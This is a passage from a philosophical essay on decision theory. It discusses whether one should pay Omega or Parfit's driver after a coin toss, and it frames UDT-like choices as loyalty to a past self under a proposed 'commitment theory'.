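Avoiding sure losses requires no concern for counterfactual selves, because the Beauty who actually exists loses money on the bets however the coin lands. Avoiding sure losses also gives no one a reason to pay Omega after seeing the toss. Someone who refuses loses nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the refusal alone isn't a Dutch book.

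### Loyalty to a past self

One can also recommend paying without calling it the rational choice. The essay that put a glitter bomb in MacAskill's second box proposes treating UDT-like advice as part of a separate subject, commitment theory, which would cover how we should make our later selves depart from the choices that are rational under decision theory. Suppose someone has made a general resolution to act as they would have committed themselves to act. They then pay Parfit's driver out of something like loyalty to their past self, or cooperation with it.

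According to the essay, this leads to the same choices as FDT. The essay also suggests that humans needn't worry much about forecasts made before they committed, since hardly anyone has predicted them in enough detail for the difference to show. If so, cases like the hidden toss would be rare for people, though perhaps not for an AI whose code others can read.

The past self, unlike a counterfactual one, existed and wanted the later self to pay. Paying after tails doesn't make the past self richer, but it respects their wishes, just as keeping a promise to someone who has died respects theirs. Many people who see no point in helping a nonexistent self would understand that motive.

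DiGiovanni's view of persons also leaves room for this motive. If your past self is like another person, you may still care about them and want to be loyal to them. He denies only that rationality requires this, and he suspects that people overestimate how firmly their resolutions bind them. The essay replies that minds are physical systems that can affect their own later states, as when you tell yourself to get up early and then do. But getting up early is much easier than burning to death, so the example may not show that a resolution would hold in that case.

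Dai has said that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks it is right, not because an earlier self resolved to. It is also hard to explain paying as loyalty to a past self if a person first hears of these ideas after the coin has landed tails. Their past self would have wanted them to pay, but never asked them to or even thought about it. Being loyal to that self means honouring a wish it would have had in circumstances that never arose, which again involves a counterfactual self. An AI switched on halfway through Omega's speech has no past self, so it could be loyal only to whoever built it.
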